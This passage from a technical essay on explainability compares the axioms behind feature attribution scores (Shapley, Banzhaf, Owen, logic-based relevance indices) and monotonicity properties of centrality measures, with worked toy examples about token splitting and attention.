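A worst-case theorem may describe models that nobody would train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also look at averages. They consider curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and find that the score can have the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. For example, suppose n = 2 and x = 1, and the baseline inputs average 0 and their squares average ¾. Under completeness, x has a score of a/4 − 1, while the slope of the curve is 2a − 1. The score is therefore negative while the output is rising whenever a is between ½ and 4, which is true of about 31% of the curves.

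They then tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starts and scored the features of 20 test inputs. One task was to say whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it. People seeking *recourse*, meaning a way to change a decision such as a refused loan, need to know this. The other task was to identify features that the output responded to unusually strongly, which helps show whether a model relies on something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. To find the correct answers for both tasks, they shifted one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded 20 outputs.

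SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, a smoothed version of it, and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images every method performed close to random guessing. The image results are weaker evidence against the methods, because each test concerned a single pixel and people usually read these scores as a map of larger regions.

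Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly. To find out whether it responds to a feature, we can try n random values near the current one and see whether the output changes. A model that doesn't respond will never fail this test. Suppose instead that the output changes by at least ε somewhere within a distance δ, and that it never changes faster than L per unit. They calculate the probability of detecting this as

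1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five tries detect the change with 92% probability. If the output changes only at the very edge of the range, half as many values reveal the change, and it takes 11 tries to pass 90%. Testing ten features together takes roughly 20,000 model runs to pass 90%, because the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

Direct tests can take much less computation when the question is narrow. Leave-one-out violates completeness, but it exactly answers questions about deleting one word, and it needs only one extra run of the model per word.

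### Which features guarantee the output

Researchers in formal logic object to the zero for "good" on different grounds. They look for a *sufficient reason*, a set of features that guarantees the output whatever values the other features take. The set is minimal if dropping any feature removes the guarantee. For "not good film", fixing "not" and "good" guarantees an output of −1, but fixing either one alone does not, so the two together are the only minimal sufficient reason.

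A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and *irrelevant* otherwise. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) describes irrelevance as a demanding condition, since the feature must be missing from every minimal sufficient reason. Equivalently, a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features that we could alter to get a different output. In the toy model, altering "not" or "good" alone is enough to change the output, so both are relevant and "film" is not.

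The Shapley value therefore gives the relevant word "good" a score of 0, the same as the irrelevant word "film". The score for "good" depends on using the empty text as the baseline. If we instead average over the presence and absence of the missing words, as these critics do, the scores are −¾ for "not", −¼ for "good" and 0 for "film".

Averaging doesn't solve the problem in general. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two binary features. If x₁ = 1, the output is 1. If x₁ = 0, the output is 3/2 when x₂ = 1 and −½ when x₂ = 0. At the input (1, 1), x₁ guarantees the output by itself, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not.

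| Features fixed at 1 | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | ¾ |
| x₁ | 1 |
| x₂ | 5/4 |
| Both | 1 |

Fixing x₁ raises the average by ¼ if we fix it first and lowers it by ¼ if we fix it second, so its Shapley value is 0. Fixing x₂ raises the average by ½ if we fix it first and has no effect if we fix it second, so its Shapley value is ¼. The irrelevant feature, x₂, therefore ranks first. This ranking doesn't violate the dummy property, because x₂ affects the output when x₁ = 0. Létoffé and colleagues construct similar examples with continuous features and smoothly changing outputs.

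In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) measured how often this happens. They checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features at all 16 inputs, about a million cases in total.

| Problem | Functions with the problem at one or more inputs | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.7% | 75% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10% |
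| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% | 4% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks first | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The right-hand column is a better guide to the risk for a single explanation, but it doesn't measure how often the problem occurs in practice, because most of the functions are arbitrary lists of 0s and 1s that no one would train a model to compute. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) extends the criticism to models with more than two classes and features with more than two values.

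Whether these rankings are misleading depends on the question. If we want to know what guaranteed the output at (1, 1), ranking x₂ first is a serious mistake. But the Shapley value explains why the output is 1 rather than the average of ¾, and someone who knew only that x₂ = 1 would be right to expect an output above that average. Relevance also has limitations, since it doesn't measure the size of an effect, and an impossible input, such as the seven-year-old with a mortgage, can be enough to make a feature relevant.

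### Keeping the Shapley value and changing the game

Marques-Silva and Huang concluded in 2023 that the use of Shapley values for explanation was "fundamentally flawed". But *The Explanation Game* (2025), by the same group, attributes the problems entirely to the value function, so the Shapley axioms can be kept.

*From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) instead defines v(S) as the probability that the model's prediction stays the same when we fix only the features in S. This solves the problem in the example with x₁ and x₂, but *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) points out that the old problems remain for models whose outputs are all 0 or 1. When such a model outputs 0, the probability of keeping that output is 1 minus the average output, so the new Shapley values are the old ones with their signs reversed. The ranking by absolute size is the same.

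The group prefers a stricter value function, which sets v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction and to 0 otherwise. In the toy model, this is the unanimity game of "not" and "good", so each gets ½ and "film" gets 0. In the other example, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. A feature now scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The scores also stay the same if we relabel the outputs, so they work for categories that have no numerical order, such as diagnoses. However, they no longer show whether a feature raised or lowered the output, or by how much.

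Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features under these scores with the top five under SHAP, measuring overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 across ten tabular datasets and was about 0 for images of handwritten digits. Their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation is too strong given the 0.84. The low overlap on most datasets shows that the choice of value function matters a lot in practice, but it can't show which ranking is better.

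### Scores built from sufficient reasons

Another response is to list all the minimal sufficient reasons and score each feature by the ones it belongs to. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, propose three such scores. ("Abductive explanation" is the technical name for a minimal sufficient reason.)

- The **Holler-Packel index** counts the reasons that contain the feature.
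- The **Deegan-Packel index** also adds up these reasons, but a reason with k features counts for only 1/k.
- The **Responsibility index** is 1/k for the smallest reason that contains the feature, where k is the number of features in it.

In one example, a bank approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and wants the loan for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. One applicant meets all these conditions. The minimal sufficient reasons are age and purpose together, credit score alone, and bank balance alone.

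Now suppose the bank also approves anyone over 20 who has a job, and this applicant has one. Age and job together become a fourth reason.

| Feature | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 2 | 1 | ½ |
| Purpose | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Job | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Credit score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bank balance | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Age ranks first on the Holler-Packel index, ties for first on the Deegan-Packel index and ties for last on the Responsibility index. Choosing a logic-based index over one based on averages therefore doesn't settle the ranking. The Responsibility index suits someone who wants the shortest route to approval, and the Holler-Packel index suits someone who wants to know which feature appears in the most routes.

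Biradar and colleagues characterise each score with its own axioms. All three scores treat features alike regardless of their position in the list and give zero to irrelevant features. The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices share a monotonicity axiom, under which a feature that keeps its old reasons and gains new ones can't lose credit. Their axioms differ only in the required total of the scores, which is the number of reasons for Deegan-Packel and, for Holler-Packel, the number of reasons containing each feature, summed over all features. The Holler-Packel requirement nearly restates the index's formula, so the uniqueness theorem is a weak argument for the index.

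No score can satisfy the shared axioms and always sum to 1. Suppose the only reason consists of x₁ alone. Then x₁ must get the full score of 1. If x₂ alone becomes a second reason, x₁ still belongs to the same reasons as before, so its score must stay at 1. By the same argument, x₂ must also get 1, and the total is 2. The Shapley value of the strict game avoids this by giving each feature ½, so x₁ loses credit because of a reason that doesn't include it.

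Biradar and colleagues tested the scores on a classifier designed to fool SHAP and LIME. It predicted defendants' risk from race alone on realistic inputs, but used harmless made-up features on unrealistic ones. SHAP and LIME rely heavily on unrealistic inputs, so they tend to miss the bias. In the version aimed at SHAP, SHAP ranked race first for 42% of defendants, while the three new scores did so for 87% to 95%. In a version aimed at LIME, LIME never put race in its top three, while the new scores ranked it first for 85% to 92%. This is good evidence that the new scores can detect a hidden dependence, although the test was built to exploit a known weakness of SHAP and LIME. Finding every sufficient reason is also impractical for most common kinds of models.

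### Building scores up from the simplest models

Taimeskhanov and Garreau drop most of the usual axioms partly because completeness, linearity and the dummy property together leave so little freedom. For a linear model, these axioms require each feature's score to be its coefficient times its distance from the baseline. For a smooth model that is nearly linear, they show that any method satisfying these axioms and a continuity property must stay close to gradient × input. For strongly curved models, the result allows large differences. In the toy model, it permits a gap of more than 3, though no word's Shapley value exceeds 1 in absolute value.

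One proposal is to start with models so simple that we can be confident about the importance scores. Each model outputs 1 inside a rectangular box and 0 outside it. We can approximate any continuous model by adding up many such boxes, each multiplied by a suitable number. Once we decide how to score a box, linearity gives us the scores for the sum, and continuity gives us those for the original model.

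The result is always an integral,

φⱼ(x, f) = ∫ f(y) dμⱼ,ₓ(y),

where φⱼ is the score of feature j and μⱼ,ₓ is a set of weights, possibly negative, on the possible inputs. In other words, each score is a weighted sum of the model's outputs, and choosing a method means choosing the weights.

One proposal for two features between 0 and 1 gives feature 1 credit for a box if its value lies within the box's range for that feature. The credit is the length of the box's side along feature 2. A longer side gives feature 1 more credit because a condition on feature 2 that nearly every input meets explains very little. Feature 1's score for a full model is then the model's average output with feature 1 held at its current value and feature 2 varying evenly from 0 to 1.

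This choice looks natural for a single box but gives strange results for other models. Suppose the model outputs x₂, and the input is (0.2, 0.3). Feature 2 gets 0.3, its own value. Feature 1 gets ½, the average value of x₂, so the feature that the model ignores ranks first. We can repair this by subtracting the model's overall average from both scores, which gives 0 to feature 1 and −0.2 to feature 2. But we make that repair to satisfy the dummy property, which the new approach was supposed to do without.

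The continuity condition is also an axiom, and quite a demanding one. It requires the scores to change very little when the model's outputs change very little, and integrated gradients violates it. For example, the function 0.01 sin(1000(x₁ − x₂)) is never more than 0.01 from zero, but integrated gradients gives scores of 10 and −10 at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). Shapley values with baseline removal satisfy the condition because they are weighted sums of a fixed number of outputs. So Taimeskhanov and Garreau have replaced a longer list of axioms with a shorter one and a choice of weights, and that choice still needs a justification.

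### How defenders of the axioms can reply

Defenders of the axioms can accept the theorem about random guessing and still use SHAP. The theorem's two rates are worst cases, and a model whose behavior far from the input has been changed to defeat a test may be very different from a trained one. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that structure from the training data or the learning algorithm could make the scores more informative than their theory suggests. Their experiments are evidence against this possibility for small networks and two local tasks, but leave it open for other models and questions.

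The scores can also be exactly right for questions that aren't local. If a model adds up a separate function of each feature, completeness and linearity make each score equal to the change in output when that feature moves from its baseline value to its current one. Someone who wants that comparison needs no other test. Létoffé and colleagues quote a less convincing defence, that SHAP has proved its worth in leading journals and had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. They reply that popularity can't establish rigour.

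A test for a particular task also involves choices that need defending. In their experiments on unusually strong responses, Bilodeau and colleagues counted a feature as important if the output varied more than it did in 80% of comparison cases. Under this rule, some features will usually count as important even if the model barely responds to any of them. A different cutoff, or a shift of 50% instead of 10%, would define a different task.

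Optimising for a badly chosen test can make a ranking useless. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show how to choose weights that, for a linear model, maximise *recall*, the share of truly important features whose scores pass a threshold. If some input gives an output above the threshold, using that output as every feature's score gives perfect recall but leaves all the features tied.

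## Which changes must raise a score or a rank

If a feature comes to matter more, its score should not fall, and perhaps its rank should not fall either. Economists who study fair division and researchers who study networks both call this kind of requirement *monotonicity*. The economists look at how a player's share changes when the game changes, while the network researchers look at how a node's score or rank changes when it receives a new link.

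### Strong monotonicity and the Shapley value

Strong monotonicity, which Lundberg and Lee call "consistency", applies to two games with the same players, such as the value functions of a model before and after further training. If none of player i's marginal contributions is lower in the second game than in the first, player i's share must not be lower either.

In 1985 the economist Peyton Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that has strong monotonicity, symmetry and completeness. The theorem needs neither linearity nor the dummy property. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) notes that the theorem still holds if strong monotonicity is replaced with a weaker condition called *marginality*. Marginality requires only that a player whose marginal contributions are the same in two games gets the same share in both.

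The toy model f = g(1 − 2n) = g − 2gn shows how the proof works.

1. In a game where every group is worth zero, all players have the same role, so by symmetry and completeness they all get zero. "Film" has the same marginal contributions in the toy model as in that game, namely none, so marginality gives it a score of 0.
2. "Not" plays no part in the term g, so deleting that term leaves its marginal contributions unchanged. In the game that remains, −2gn, "not" and "good" have the same role, "film" gets 0 and the total is −2, so "not" gets −1. By marginality, it also gets −1 in the toy model.
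3. Completeness leaves −1 − (−1) − 0 = 0 for "good".

For a longer sum of unanimity games, we repeat step 2 for each player who is missing from at least one term. Any players who appear in every term have the same role, so they split the remaining value equally.

Marginality is harder to reject than linearity. The rule that rescales leave-one-out scores to make them sum correctly gives "not" a score of −⅔ in the toy model. If we delete the term g, the leave-one-out scores become −2, −2 and 0, and rescaling them to sum to −2 gives "not" a score of −1. The effect of "not" is the same in both models, but its score changes because of a term that doesn't involve it. Someone with no interest in adding models together could still find this unacceptable.

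The proof moves from one game to another, so whether it works depends on which games we allow. *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (2008) notes that Shapley's own axioms single out his value among games where adding a player never lowers a group's worth, but not among games where adding a player always raises it. The paper gives a new proof of Young's theorem and shows that it holds for several well-known classes of games. A theorem about all games doesn't automatically cover a model that outputs probabilities, because its outputs can't exceed 1 and it can therefore produce only some games.

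### A higher score can mean a lower rank

Strong monotonicity compares a feature's score with the same feature's score in another model, but it doesn't limit how much other features' scores can rise. Suppose a model outputs 0.5x₁ + 0.2x₂, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). The Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.2. If we add 0.1x₁ + x₂ to the model, x₁'s score rises to 0.6, as strong monotonicity requires, but x₂'s score rises to 1.2 and overtakes it. This is correct because x₂ now has the larger effect.

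When features are ranked by the absolute size of their scores, a feature's score can rise while its rank falls. Suppose we weaken the negation in the toy model to g(1 − 0.5n), so that "not good film" scores 0.5 instead of −1. The marginal contribution of "not" after "good" rises from −2 to −½, and its Shapley value rises from −1 to −¼. "Good" now has a Shapley value of ¾, so "not" drops from first place to second.

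If the output v(T) rises for one set of words T and every other output stays the same, the Shapley scores of the words in T all rise by the same amount and the scores of all other words fall. No word outside T can therefore overtake a word inside it when words are ranked by signed score. For example, suppose the output for "not good" rises from −1 to −0.4, while "not good film" stays at −1. "Not" and "good" each gain 0.1 and "film" loses 0.2, which makes the scores −0.9, 0.1 and −0.2. But when words are ranked by absolute score, "film" is now above "good", although the two were tied before and the change raised the score of "good".

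### Size, density and score monotonicity

Boldi and Vigna test eleven measures of node centrality in graphs against three axioms. Two of the axioms use graphs built from a clique, in which every node links to every other, and a ring, in which each node links only to the next.

- **Size:** the graph consists of a clique and a separate ring. If the clique keeps growing while the ring stays the same, the clique's nodes must eventually score higher. If the ring keeps growing while the clique stays the same, the ring's nodes must eventually score higher.
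- **Density:** a clique and a ring have the same number of nodes, and a pair of opposite links connects a node in one to a node in the other. The connecting node in the clique must score higher than the one in the ring.
- **Score monotonicity:** adding a link to a node must raise its score.

The only one of the eleven measures that satisfies all three is *harmonic centrality*,

H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x),

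where the sum runs over all the other nodes y, and d(y, x) is the number of links on the shortest path from y to x. A node that cannot reach x adds nothing. Boldi and Vigna defined the measure as a correction to *closeness*, which dates from the 1940s and is 1 divided by the total distance to x from all the nodes that can reach it. (Their later work credits harmonic centrality to a 1965 paper by Murray Beauchamp.)

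Closeness fails all three axioms, and a three-node graph shows that it violates score monotonicity. If the only link is z→y, the total distance to y is 1, so y's closeness is also 1. Adding x→y raises the total distance to 2, so y's closeness falls to ½, while its harmonic centrality rises from 1 to 2.

PageRank satisfies density and score monotonicity but fails both halves of the size axiom. In both a clique and a ring, each node passes on as much as it receives, apart from damping, so every node scores 1/(1 − 0.85) ≈ 6.67 regardless of the size of either group. In-degree and Katz's index satisfy the half of the axiom about growing cliques, but lengthening a ring never raises its nodes' scores enough to overtake those in a clique. Harmonic centrality satisfies this other half, but its scores grow slowly as the ring gets longer. A node in a clique of five scores 4, and a ring needs 32 nodes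 before each of them scores more than that.

The size axiom makes more sense for communities of web pages than for tokens. If tokens formed a ring in which each attended only to the next, the axiom would require them to outrank a token that several others attend to directly, as long as the ring was long enough. Boldi and Vigna admit that their axioms are somewhat arbitrary and encourage others to propose more.

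Boldi and Vigna also tried the measures on about 25 million web pages with 149 search queries. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards relevant pages near the top, harmonic centrality scored 0.144, PageRank scored at most 0.109, and an arbitrary order scored 0.059. A simple measure that also satisfies all three axioms, a page's in-degree multiplied by the number of pages that can reach it, came second with 0.137. But after the researchers removed the links between pages on the same site, PageRank did slightly better than harmonic centrality. These results are weak evidence for the axioms, because the differences were small compared with the statistical uncertainty and ordinary text matching scored 0.584.

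### Why a higher score is not enough

A new link can raise a node's score but lower its rank, because another node may gain more. *Rank Monotonicity in Centrality Measures* (Boldi, Luongo and Vigna, 2017) gives an example with three nodes. Node y links to z, z links to itself, and only x has a point of its own, so y and z both score 0. Adding the link x→y, with a damping factor of 0.85, raises y's score to 0.85. But z gains credit from y and more through its link to itself, so its score rises to about 4.82 and y now ranks below it.

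*Rank monotonicity* requires that after we add a link to a node y, every node that scored lower than y still scores lower, and no node that tied with y scores higher. The strict version also requires y to score higher than every node it tied with before, so a measure that gives every node the same score satisfies rank monotonicity but not the strict version.

Boldi and colleagues prove that harmonic centrality has strict rank monotonicity on all directed graphs, because a new link x→y can bring a node w closer to another node z only through y. For example, if the link shortens the distance from w to y from 4 to 2, and z is one step beyond y, then w adds ½ − ¼ = 0.25 more to y's score but only ⅓ − ⅕ ≈ 0.13 more to z's.

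PageRank and Katz's index also have strict rank monotonicity if no node scores zero, which is always true when each node has a point of its own. When y receives a new link, no other node that scored at or below y gains as much as y does. In the seven-node graph, y and w tied at 2.7 and z led with 3.295. Adding a link from c to y gives these PageRank scores.

| Node | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
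| y | 2.7 | 3.125 | +0.425 |
| z | 3.295 | 3.656 | +0.361 |
| w | 2.7 | 2.275 | −0.425 |

Node y, previously tied with w, now ranks above it. Node z still ranks above y, which the axiom allows because z ranked above y before the change.

The condition about zeros can matter in practice. To find what influenced one output, someone might reverse the links of an attribution graph and start the walk only at that output. Every node without a path to the output then scores zero, and a new link can cause the same problem as in the three-node example.

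Betweenness, which counts the shortest paths that pass through a node, violates rank monotonicity even when every node can reach every other. Boldi and colleagues found a graph in which nodes x and y both score zero. Adding a link from x to y creates a new shortest path through x but none through y, so x then outranks y. Closeness violates rank monotonicity in general, but satisfies the weaker version when every node can reach every other.

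The proof for PageRank also covers weighted links if a single node shifts weight towards a single target. This is useful for attention, where each token's weights sum to 1, so a token can attend more to one token only by attending less to others. If one token in an attention head shifts its attention towards y, y's PageRank score rises and no token that scored the same as y or lower can overtake it. The theorem does not cover cases where several tokens change their attention at once.

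### Links that run both ways

A friendship, unlike a link between web pages, has no direction. Adding one gives both people a new connection, so Boldi, Furia and Vigna (2023), in *Monotonicity in undirected networks*, require both ends to benefit. Both scores must rise for score monotonicity, while rank monotonicity requires that neither end be overtaken by another node.

Most measures that satisfy rank monotonicity on directed graphs fail this test, including harmonic centrality, Katz's index and PageRank. An example for closeness starts with six nodes linked in a row, a–b–c–d–e–f. Ten extra nodes are attached to a, 36 to d, two to e and two to f, each by a single link. Adding a link between a and f then turns the row into a ring.

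| Node | Total distance before | Total distance after |
|---|---|---|
| a | 191 | 173 |
| f | 189 | 143 |
| Either extra node at e | 193 | 171 |

A smaller total means a higher closeness, so both ends of the new link improve their scores. But a moves closer only to e, f and their four extra nodes, which lowers its total by 18. Each extra node at e moves two steps closer to a and its ten extra nodes, which lowers its total by 22. These nodes ranked below a before the change and rank above it afterwards, although neither gained a link.

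PageRank can even lower the score of a node that gains a link. Suppose p and q are linked only to each other, and five other nodes form a separate clique. With a damping factor of 0.85, all seven nodes score 6.67. Linking p to a clique member r raises r to 9.37 and the other four members to 7.15, but lowers p to 5.39 and q to 3.29. Before the change, p and q sent all their credit to each other, apart from damping. Now p sends half its credit to r, and r sends only a fifth of its own back.

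That graph starts in two pieces, but Boldi and colleagues also construct connected graphs, for every damping factor between 0 and 1, on which PageRank violates both kinds of monotonicity. Either the more important or the less important end of the new link can lose score or rank, so knowing which end ranks higher is not enough to predict which will benefit. For any given connected graph, a damping factor close enough to 1 prevents these violations, because PageRank then ranks nodes almost exactly by their number of links.

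They also looked for violations in a network of about two million film actors, where two actors are linked if they appeared in the same film. About 4% of the new pairings they tried caused a violation. For example, making a film with Meryl Streep would lower the PageRank score of the much less prominent Yasuhiro Tsushima and let other actors overtake him. They chose some of the pairs because one actor ranked near the very top and the other near the bottom, so 4% isn't an estimate for typical pairs. They found no pairing that would hurt both actors, and left open whether one could exist.

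### At least one end must benefit

*Semi-monotonicity* requires a new two-way link to benefit at least one of its ends. *Score and rank semi-monotonicity for closeness, betweenness, and distance–decay centralities* (Boldi, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2024) proves the rank version for closeness, harmonic centrality and betweenness. In the ring example, f is the end that keeps its place.

Their method relies on shortest paths, so it doesn't work for PageRank. *Semi-Monotonicity for Spectral Centrality Measures* (Boldi, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) settles that case by proving that the score of one end of a new link always grows by a larger factor than the score of any node outside the link. For example, when p joins r, r's score grows by 41% and no other score grows by more than 8%. A node that started no higher than r and grew by a smaller factor must end up lower, so r's rank cannot fall.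 The proof covers PageRank and Katz's index on all connected undirected graphs, and it shows that a new link can never lower the PageRank scores of both ends.

| Measure | Rank monotonicity, directed graphs | Score monotonicity, undirected | Rank monotonicity, undirected | Rank semi-monotonicity, undirected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of links | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Harmonic centrality | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds |
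| Katz's index | Holds if no score is zero | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| PageRank | Holds if no score is zero | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Closeness | Fails | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Betweenness | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds |

The undirected results in the table are for connected graphs. Semi-monotonicity is little help in predicting what will happen to a particular token, because it doesn't identify in advance which endpoint will benefit.

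### What a token ranking needs

The requirements differ in what changes as well as in what must rise.

| Requirement | What changes | What stays fixed | What must happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong monotonicity | The model, with no fall in any of feature i's marginal contributions | The set of features | Feature i's score does not fall |
| Score monotonicity | Node y gains a link | All other links | Node y's score rises |
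| Rank monotonicity | Node y gains a link | All other links | No node at or below y's level overtakes it |
| Rank semi-monotonicity | Two nodes gain a link to each other | All other links | At least one of the two is not overtaken |

Inclusion monotonicity doesn't belong in this table, because it compares two nodes in the same graph and nothing changes.

Scores that represent shares of an output should satisfy strong monotonicity. A rank guarantee would be wrong for them, because a change that helps one feature slightly may help another much more. Rank monotonicity is more useful for a ranking based on attention, and it is much easier to satisfy if the links keep their direction. Replacing each attention weight with a two-way link removes PageRank's guarantee of rank monotonicity.

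The difference matters when software keeps only the top K tokens in memory. Under strong monotonicity, a token's score can rise from 0.5 to 0.6 and the software may still discard the token because others have overtaken it. Under strict rank monotonicity, a token that gains a link must rank above every token it previously tied or outranked, so it keeps its place in the top K.

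## How duplicated and split tokens should share credit

Symmetry requires equal scores for two features that play the same role, but it doesn't determine what should happen to the scores when one feature becomes two. This problem arises constantly in language models because a tokenizer may keep a word whole or split it into pieces. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) gives the example of "table", which a model can receive as one token or as "ta" and "ble". A similar problem arises in tabular datasets that record a height in both inches and centimetres.

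There are three natural demands on the scores, and they conflict:

- **Shared credit:** the scores of the two parts add up to the score of the whole.
- **Full credit:** each part scores as much as the whole did.
- **No side effects:** the scores of all other features stay the same.

Completeness requires the scores to add up to a fixed total for a given output. So if splitting a token in two changes neither the output nor the other features' scores, the two parts must share the original token's credit. If each part keeps full credit, the other features' scores must change to preserve the total. The scores that Biradar and colleagues build from sufficient reasons don't have to add up to a fixed total, so two features that each guarantee the output can both get full credit.

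### Cutting "good" in two

Suppose the tokenizer cuts "good" into two pieces and the model needs both. The toy model becomes

f = g₁g₂(1 − 2n),

where g₁ and g₂ are 1 if the corresponding piece is present. The output is the same as before for every text made of whole words. "Film" still scores zero, so we can ignore it.

The Shapley value gives −1/6 to each piece and −⅔ to "not", so the total for "good" changes from 0 to −⅓ and the value for "not" changes from −1 to −⅔. Integrated gradients gives the same numbers, since the gradient for "not" is −2t², which averages −⅔, and the gradient for each piece is t(1 − 2t), which averages −1/6.

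The change comes from the order in which the tokens arrive. As one token, "good" arrives before "not" half the time, so its positive and negative effects cancel out. As two tokens, it has no effect until both pieces have arrived, and both arrive before "not" only a third of the time. The word's total credit is therefore ⅓ − ⅔ = −⅓.

Splitting a word into more pieces makes this worse. If the tokenizer cuts "good" into its four letters, the word's total is −⅗ and "not" scores −⅖, so "good", which previously tied for last place, now ranks first among words. "Not" still ranks first among tokens, because each letter scores −0.15.

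*False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (2009) describes the same effect among voters. When a motion needs all n voters, each has 1/n of the power, but k voters who merge into one have only 1/(n − k + 1) together. For example, two of three voters hold ⅔ of the power separately but ½ as a single voter. A voter could therefore gain power by splitting in two, just as "good" gets more of the blame for "not good" when it is split.

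Splitting a word into two tokens changes the game on which the Shapley value is computed. The value function now also covers texts that contain only half the word, and the model's output for those texts affects the scores. This is a valid defense of the Shapley value, but someone who wants to know which word mattered has little reason to care what the model does with half of "good".

### The merging property and the Banzhaf value

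The *Banzhaf value*, which comes from the study of voting power, satisfies the demand for shared credit. It averages a player's marginal contributions over all sets of other players, with equal weight on every set:

Bᵢ(v) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ [v(S ∪ i) − v(S)].

The Shapley value instead gives equal weight to every order of arrival, which puts more weight on very small and very large sets.

The *merging property*, also called 2-efficiency, requires that if two players merge into one, the merged player's score equals the sum of their old scores. To see why the Banzhaf value has this property, take any set S that contains neither i nor j. Player i joins S either before or after j, with equal weight, and the same is true of j. The sum of their average contributions is

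Let v(S) be the model's output when only the tokens in S are present, and suppose tokens i and j are added to S one after the other, with either order equally likely. Token i's average contribution is ½[v(S ∪ i) − v(S)] + ½[v(S ∪ i ∪ j) − v(S ∪ j)], and token j's is ½[v(S ∪ j) − v(S)] + ½[v(S ∪ i ∪ j) − v(S ∪ i)]. The two contributions sum to v(S ∪ i ∪ j) − v(S), the effect of adding both tokens. If i and j are duplicates, so that adding the second changes nothing, each gets half of this total. Each also gets half if i and j are pieces of a split word and neither piece changes the output alone.

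The terms with only one of the two players cancel, which leaves the merged player's contribution to S, v(S ∪ i ∪ j) − v(S).

The merging property comes from Lehrer's *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value* (1988), which used it and related properties to characterise the Banzhaf value. Casajus showed in *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value* (2010) that the merging property is enough when combined with only one other requirement, that a player who adds the same amount to every group must score that amount. This requirement is slightly stronger than the dummy property, which covers only players who add nothing. Symmetry and linearity follow from the two together.

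The three-player unanimity game, where the full group is worth 1 and every smaller group is worth 0, shows why the merging property conflicts with completeness. If any two players merge, two players remain, and symmetry and completeness give each of them ½. The merging property then requires the scores of every pair in the original game to sum to ½, so each player gets ¼. These scores sum to ¾, but completeness requires 1.

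| Pieces of "good" | Shapley: "good" in total | Shapley: "not" | Banzhaf: "good" in total | Banzhaf: "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | −⅓ | −⅔ | 0 | −½ |
| 3 | −½ | −½ | 0 | −¼ |
| 4 | −⅗ | −⅖ | 0 | −⅛ |

The Banzhaf value keeps "good" at 0 however many pieces it has, but splitting "good" can still change the score of "not". If "film" added 0.3 to the output, it would score 0.3 in every row, and cutting "good" into four pieces would rank "film" above "not". Rescaling the scores to restore completeness doesn't help in general. In the three-player game, it would raise each score to ⅓, so two players would again have a total of ⅔ before merging and ½ after.

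*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) suggests that the merging property may suit feature scores better than completeness when features interact in ways that we can't attribute to any one of them. The merging property is a reasonable choice for comparing different groupings of the same features, but it is less useful for comparing a split word with the words around it.

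### Keeping the pieces of a word together

The *Owen value* satisfies completeness, shared credit and no side effects, but it requires specifying in advance which features belong together. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that the calculation is the same as for the Shapley value, except that it uses only the orders in which the members of each group arrive consecutively.

If the two pieces of "good" form a group, "not" never arrives between them. "Not" therefore scores −1, as it did before the split, and each piece scores 0. In general, a group's total equals its Shapley value in the game where each group is a single player, as *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) notes. So if we group tokens into words, the word totals don't depend on the tokenizer, as long as the model's output doesn't either.

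A drawback of the Owen value is that features in different groups can play the same role but get different scores. For x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero and the first two features grouped together, it gives ¼, ¼ and ½. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) lists the five axioms that uniquely determine the Owen value, which include separate symmetry conditions for players and for groups.

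The scores also depend on which tokens we group together. If we group the whole phrase "not good", with "not" and both pieces of "good" together, the scores go back to −⅔, −1/6 and −1/6. To still treat the pieces of "good" as one word within the phrase, we need groups within groups. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) does this for images, with a hierarchy from large regions to single pixels.

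Grouping also saves computation. Fifty tokens have about 10¹⁵ subsets, but if they form ten words of five tokens each, the Owen value needs the model's output for fewer than 164,000 of them. *SCAR* (2025) uses this shortcut to divide a reward among parts of a language model's response, with groups based on grammar.

### Choosing the unit of text

Many researchers score the tokens and then combine the scores. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds up the SHAP values of the tokens in each word. This preserves completeness, but in the toy model it gives "good" a score of −⅓, while treating the whole word as one player gives 0.

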